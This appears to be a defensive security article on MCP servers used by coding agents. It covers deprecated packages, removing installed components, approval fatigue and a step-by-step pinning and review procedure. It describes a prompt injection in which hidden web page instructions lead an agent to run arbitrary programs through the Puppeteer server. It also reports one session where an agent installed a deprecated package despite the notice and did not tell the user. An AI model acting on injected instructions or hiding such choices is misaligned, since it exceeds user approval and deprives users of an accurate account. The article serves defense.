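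Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server (one whose maintainers advise against using it). In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Because the study included only sessions involving a deprecated server, it can't show what share of all sessions, or of all MCP installations, end with one.

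The deprecated packages had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025. This shows they are still widely used, but not how often an agent chose them, because old settings files also trigger downloads.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Hidden instructions on a web page can make the agent use the server to start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The agent program allows the call even if the user approved only browsing. The maintainers closed the report because they had archived the repository in May 2025, and they plan no fixes. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

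None of the four flaws has a CVE number for a scanner to find, and a deprecation notice doesn't reliably help either. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user. npm also restricts which packages can be removed: no other public package may depend on the package, only one person may own it, and its downloads over the previous week must number under 300. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and six owners, so it didn't qualify.

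Administrators can search their MCP settings for the deprecated servers and replace them with the service owner's version where one exists. If none does, someone has to take over maintenance or remove the server. Administrators can also approve one server for each service in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to recall a package name.

### Removing what users have already installed

When a marketplace removes a harmful component, installed copies stay in place, as happened with the Paperclip clones, and other services may keep distributing the files. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that the public download proxy for the Go programming language still served malicious modules after their repositories disappeared from GitHub. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main mirrors of PyPI.

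Revocation therefore has to happen on the users' machines, which requires an inventory of what is installed where. Ordinary inventories often miss MCP servers. As Help Net Security explains, a server started through npx doesn't appear as an installed application and may not be in any project's dependency file. Security software detects only a trusted program, Node, installing a public package. An inventory of agent components has to include the agents' settings files, their skill and plugin folders, and the package runners' caches.

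Once an administrator knows which machines have the component, they need to stop it, remove its settings entry, and delete every copy, including those in the company's own mirror. Otherwise, an old lock file or container image can bring it back. If the component was malicious, the administrator also needs to replace the passwords and keys it could read, preferably after removing the malware, because the TanStack malware deleted files when tokens were revoked.

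### Why approving every change doesn't work

A company could ask users to approve each update, but people stop reading prompts when they see too many, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic used the result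 to promote its automatic alternative. But the test environment alone can't easily explain the drop, since it stayed the same throughout.

That alternative, auto mode, has a model check commands instead of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But it doesn't replace reviewing updates. According to Anthropic, auto mode allows by default the installation of packages that a project already declares. A new version of such a package can be harmful.

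Sandboxing and reviewing updates in batches both reduce the number of prompts without giving up control. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% after Claude Code gained a sandbox that limits write and network access. In Corelight's lab, 23 packages of one server changed within five weeks. Prompting for each change would have interrupted the user at least 23 times, while reviewing them together once a month would have required one or two decisions, each with time to look at the differences.

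### A worked procedure for the accounts server

Suppose a company wants to use version 1.4.0 of the accounts server, which is written in Python and has a lock file with digests. An administrator finds the commit for this release, confirms that it belongs to the project's own main branch, and checks that the project still receives security fixes. The administrator then downloads it into a folder named after the commit:

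```
git clone <REPOSITORY> /opt/mcp/accounts/<COMMIT>
cd /opt/mcp/accounts/<COMMIT>
git checkout <COMMIT>
git rev-parse HEAD
```

The last command has to print the chosen commit. If it does, a reviewer reads the server's code and tool definitions, looks for anything it downloads while running, and checks the packages in the lock file for known flaws and very recent releases. Only then does the administrator install them:

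```
uv sync --locked --no-dev
```

A locked install uses the versions in the lock file and stops if that file no longer fits the project's declared dependencies. It should run in a sandbox without passwords or keys, because packages can run code during installation. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious packages attacked during installation.

The agent's settings start the installed program directly, without uvx:

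```json
{
  "accounts": {
    "command": "/opt/mcp/accounts/<COMMIT>/.venv/bin/python",
    "args": ["/opt/mcp/accounts/<COMMIT>/accounts_server.py"]
  }
}
```

The administrator switches off any update check in the server itself and makes the folder read-only for the account that runs it. That account can reach only the database, where it can add rows to one table. An inventory entry records the decision:

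```
component      accounts server 1.4.0
source         <REPOSITORY> at <COMMIT>
lock file      sha256:<DIGEST>
files          sha256:<DIGEST-OF-INSTALLED-FILES>
tools          sha256:<DIGEST-OF-TOOL-DEFINITIONS>
installed on   <MACHINES>
approved       <DATE> by <REVIEWER>
```

Every night, a script compares the installed files with the recorded digest, checks the lock file against new security advisories, and reports if the maintainers have archived the repository. Lagermann, who ran Corelight's study, told Zorz that every night he reviews the servers he maintains, and that he updates a vulnerable one the next morning. The agent program checks the tool definitions for changes whenever the server sends them, and a firewall reports connections to anything but the database.

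When version 1.5.0 appears, the administrator notes the date and, unless the release repairs an urgent flaw, leaves it alone for at least seven days. The new version then goes into its own folder, next to the old one. The command `git diff <OLD-COMMIT> <NEW-COMMIT>` shows what has changed in the code, and a comparison of the lock files shows which packages are different. A trial run with an invented database supplies the new tool definitions. The reviewer gets a summary with the full differences attached:

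```
code          6 files changed, 1 new outside address
packages      3 updated, 1 added, newest released 9 days ago
tools         1 description changed, 1 tool added
access        no new rights requested
```

Here the reviewer would start with the new outside address, since the server previously contacted only the database. If there is a good reason for the new address, the reviewer approves the new commit, lock file and tool definitions together. The administrator changes the two paths in the settings, updates the inventory, and tries the new version on a few machines before updating the rest.

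If 1.5.0 causes errors, the administrator can restore the two old paths and restart the server. The old folder still has all its packages, so nothing needs downloading. Restoring the program doesn't undo changes that 1.5.0 made to the database, so the database needs its own backup. If 1.5.0 fixed a flaw in 1.4.0, going back brings the flaw back too, and the administrator may have to switch the server off until a corrected release is ready.
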